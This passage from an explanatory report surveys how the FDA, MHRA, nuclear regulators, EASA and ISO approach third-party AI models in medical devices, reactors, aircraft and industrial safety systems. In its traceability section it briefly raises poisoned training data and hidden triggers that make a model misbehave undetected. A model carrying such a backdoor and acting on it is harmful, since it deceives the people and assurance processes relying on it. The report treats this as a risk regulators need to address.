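The FDA is still deciding its general policy. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), asking for views on how to assess risk, evaluate devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and manufacturers do not have to follow it.

Third-party models are one of the main concerns in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA observes that many devices depend on models whose training data and architecture are largely unknown to the device maker. When an error occurs, it may be hard to tell whether the device or the underlying model caused it. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*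 adds that the model's developer may update it after the device is on the market.

The paper suggests judging risk by how actively the device intervenes, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The referral-letter tool would rate low on activity because it only provides information, but high on harm because an omission could delay cancer treatment. It might fall outside US device law, since the FDA considers whether a health professional can independently evaluate a program's output.

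#### Testing a device like a doctor

No maker can test a device on every question a user might ask. The FDA is therefore considering an approach based on how hospitals train and accredit doctors. A device would first pass benchmark tests of its medical knowledge, safety and communication. The maker would then confirm that the device worked in realistic conditions. The evidence might come from old patient records, from running the device without letting its answers affect care, or from a clinical study.

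The comparison with doctors is weak because an exam can cover a small part of medicine only if those who pass it have many related abilities, which people usually do and a model may not. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) cites research in which small changes to the wording of medical questions reduced language models' accuracy by up to 38%. Such changes would rarely mislead a doctor who knew the answer. The confirmation stage is therefore much more important than the benchmark.

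The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring works well for errors that users notice, but a consultant who reads only the summary of a referral letter will not notice that a symptom is missing. The maker would therefore need someone to regularly compare a sample of summaries with the full letters.

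#### Responses and next steps

Comments closed on 19 October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asked the FDA to refine them and warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products. Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the FDA had received hundreds of comments in all.

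The agency intends to turn the responses into formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Meanwhile, in 2026 it gave Breakthrough Device designation to at least two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, Cognita Chest X-Ray in March and Aidoc's First Read in June. The designation speeds up development and review but does not allow a company to sell the device.

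### The position in Britain

In March 2023, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer claims no medical purpose for it, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be one. The company that makes the medical claim therefore takes on the regulatory duties, even if another company trained the model.

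The referral-letter tool might well count as a medical device. In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance on software that listens to consultations and writes notes, and said that products using generative AI to summarise consultations would probably count as medical devices.

The MHRA has also run AI Airlock since 2024, a programme in which it works with companies to test AI products that are difficult to regulate. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. It is unconfirmed whether the MHRA had changed its position on third-party models by late 2026.

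### Nuclear regulators

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the UK, the United States and Canada jointly published principles for developing AI systems for nuclear use. The principles create no new legal requirements. They advise developers to keep using established safety engineering and to consider how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. The FDA proposed almost the same two scales two years later.

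The NRC also commissioned Southwest Research Institute to find gaps in its regulatory guides. In its 2024 assessment, the institute found, for example, that some guides assume a person will take an action that an AI system might take instead. Such an assessment can help the NRC revise its guidance, but it does not give plants a method for accepting a model.

The legal definition of dedication does not exclude learned models. A plant could in principle treat a file of weights as part of a commercial-grade item, write critical characteristics for it and try to verify them. Built-in quality would be particularly hard to verify. A SIL certificate might not help, because the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above and contains no method for assessing a learned model. It is unconfirmed whether any plant has dedicated a learned model for a safety function,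 or whether any guidance explains how.

### The criticism from Guerra and Khlaaf

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf wrote the AI Now Institute's report. Guerra specialises in assuring commercial instruments for nuclear plants, and AI Now Institute's *New work on AI energy infrastructure and regulatory safety* introduces her as one of the institute's advisers. They mainly criticise the use of language models to write licensing documents, but some of their objections also apply to installing models in reactors.

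Guerra and Khlaaf explain that a licence application records how well the operator understands the plant's risks. If a model writes the application, the operator may have a convincing document without that understanding. Microsoft's proposal for a tool to write these applications included an example in which a user asks the model to describe an image from a licence renewal. They respond that anyone who needed this help would be unqualified to do the work.

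Expert review of the model's text may not solve the problem, because people tend to trust automated output and subtle errors are hard to spot in a fluent document. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a NASA study that found no substantiated evidence that language models can write suitable safety arguments. The study also warned that automating the work changes the reviewer's job in ways that might "set the human up to fail". The consultant who reads summaries of referral letters faces a similar difficulty.

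Their numerical comparison is less convincing. They say nuclear systems need 95% to 99% reliability, and contrast this with a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly. The test dates from 2024, and its designers chose questions that language models found difficult. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would make an error in a licensing document, and a general benchmark can't replace measuring that directly.

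Their argument about traceability does not depend on those scores. Nuclear developers must document every stage of a system's development so that a reviewer can confirm nobody has compromised it. The buyer of a commercial model often cannot find out where its data came from or who labelled it. An attacker could have planted misleading text in the training data, or a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and ordinary tests might not reveal either.

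Dedication allows for some missing records, as EPRI's reactor example shows. But a plant that buys a commercial model cannot make up for missing training records by inspecting the code and interviewing its authors, so the objection remains serious even under the more flexible rules for commercial products.

### Aviation and industrial safety

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has addressed reused models more directly. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks a company to assess the effect of reusing a trained model before adding it to an aircraft system. The company compares the model's original purpose and operating conditions with the new ones, checks whether the documentation is adequate and decides whether the model needs retraining.

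For off-the-shelf models, EASA also asks the company to analyse any functions it does not need and prepare to deactivate them. EPRI treats unused functions in commercial controllers similarly. This approach is practical for a model that detects runways and has a separate output for detecting vehicles, but much less so for a general-purpose language model, whose functions are rarely separate. The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI and invited comments.

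ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI in functional safety, the same field as IEC 61508. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a product could be certified against. It classifies AI by its role in the system and, separately, by whether engineers have suitable methods for assuring the technology.

| Technology class | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|
| Class I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
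| Class II | Not fully with existing standards, but other suitable methods are available |
| Class III | No suitable set of methods is known |

The model's role matters because recommending maintenance dates can do less damage than deciding when to shut down a machine. The class of technology matters much less if segregation prevents the model from affecting any safety function. A narrow image classifier might belong to Class II if engineers can define its task and test it thoroughly. An open-ended language model used in a safety function would probably belong to Class III.

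The two standards committees behind the report have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, intended to include requirements as well as guidance and examples. It is unconfirmed whether they had published it by late 2026. Until they publish it, a manufacturer that wants to use a third-party model in an industrial safety function must agree with its assessor on which methods are good enough.
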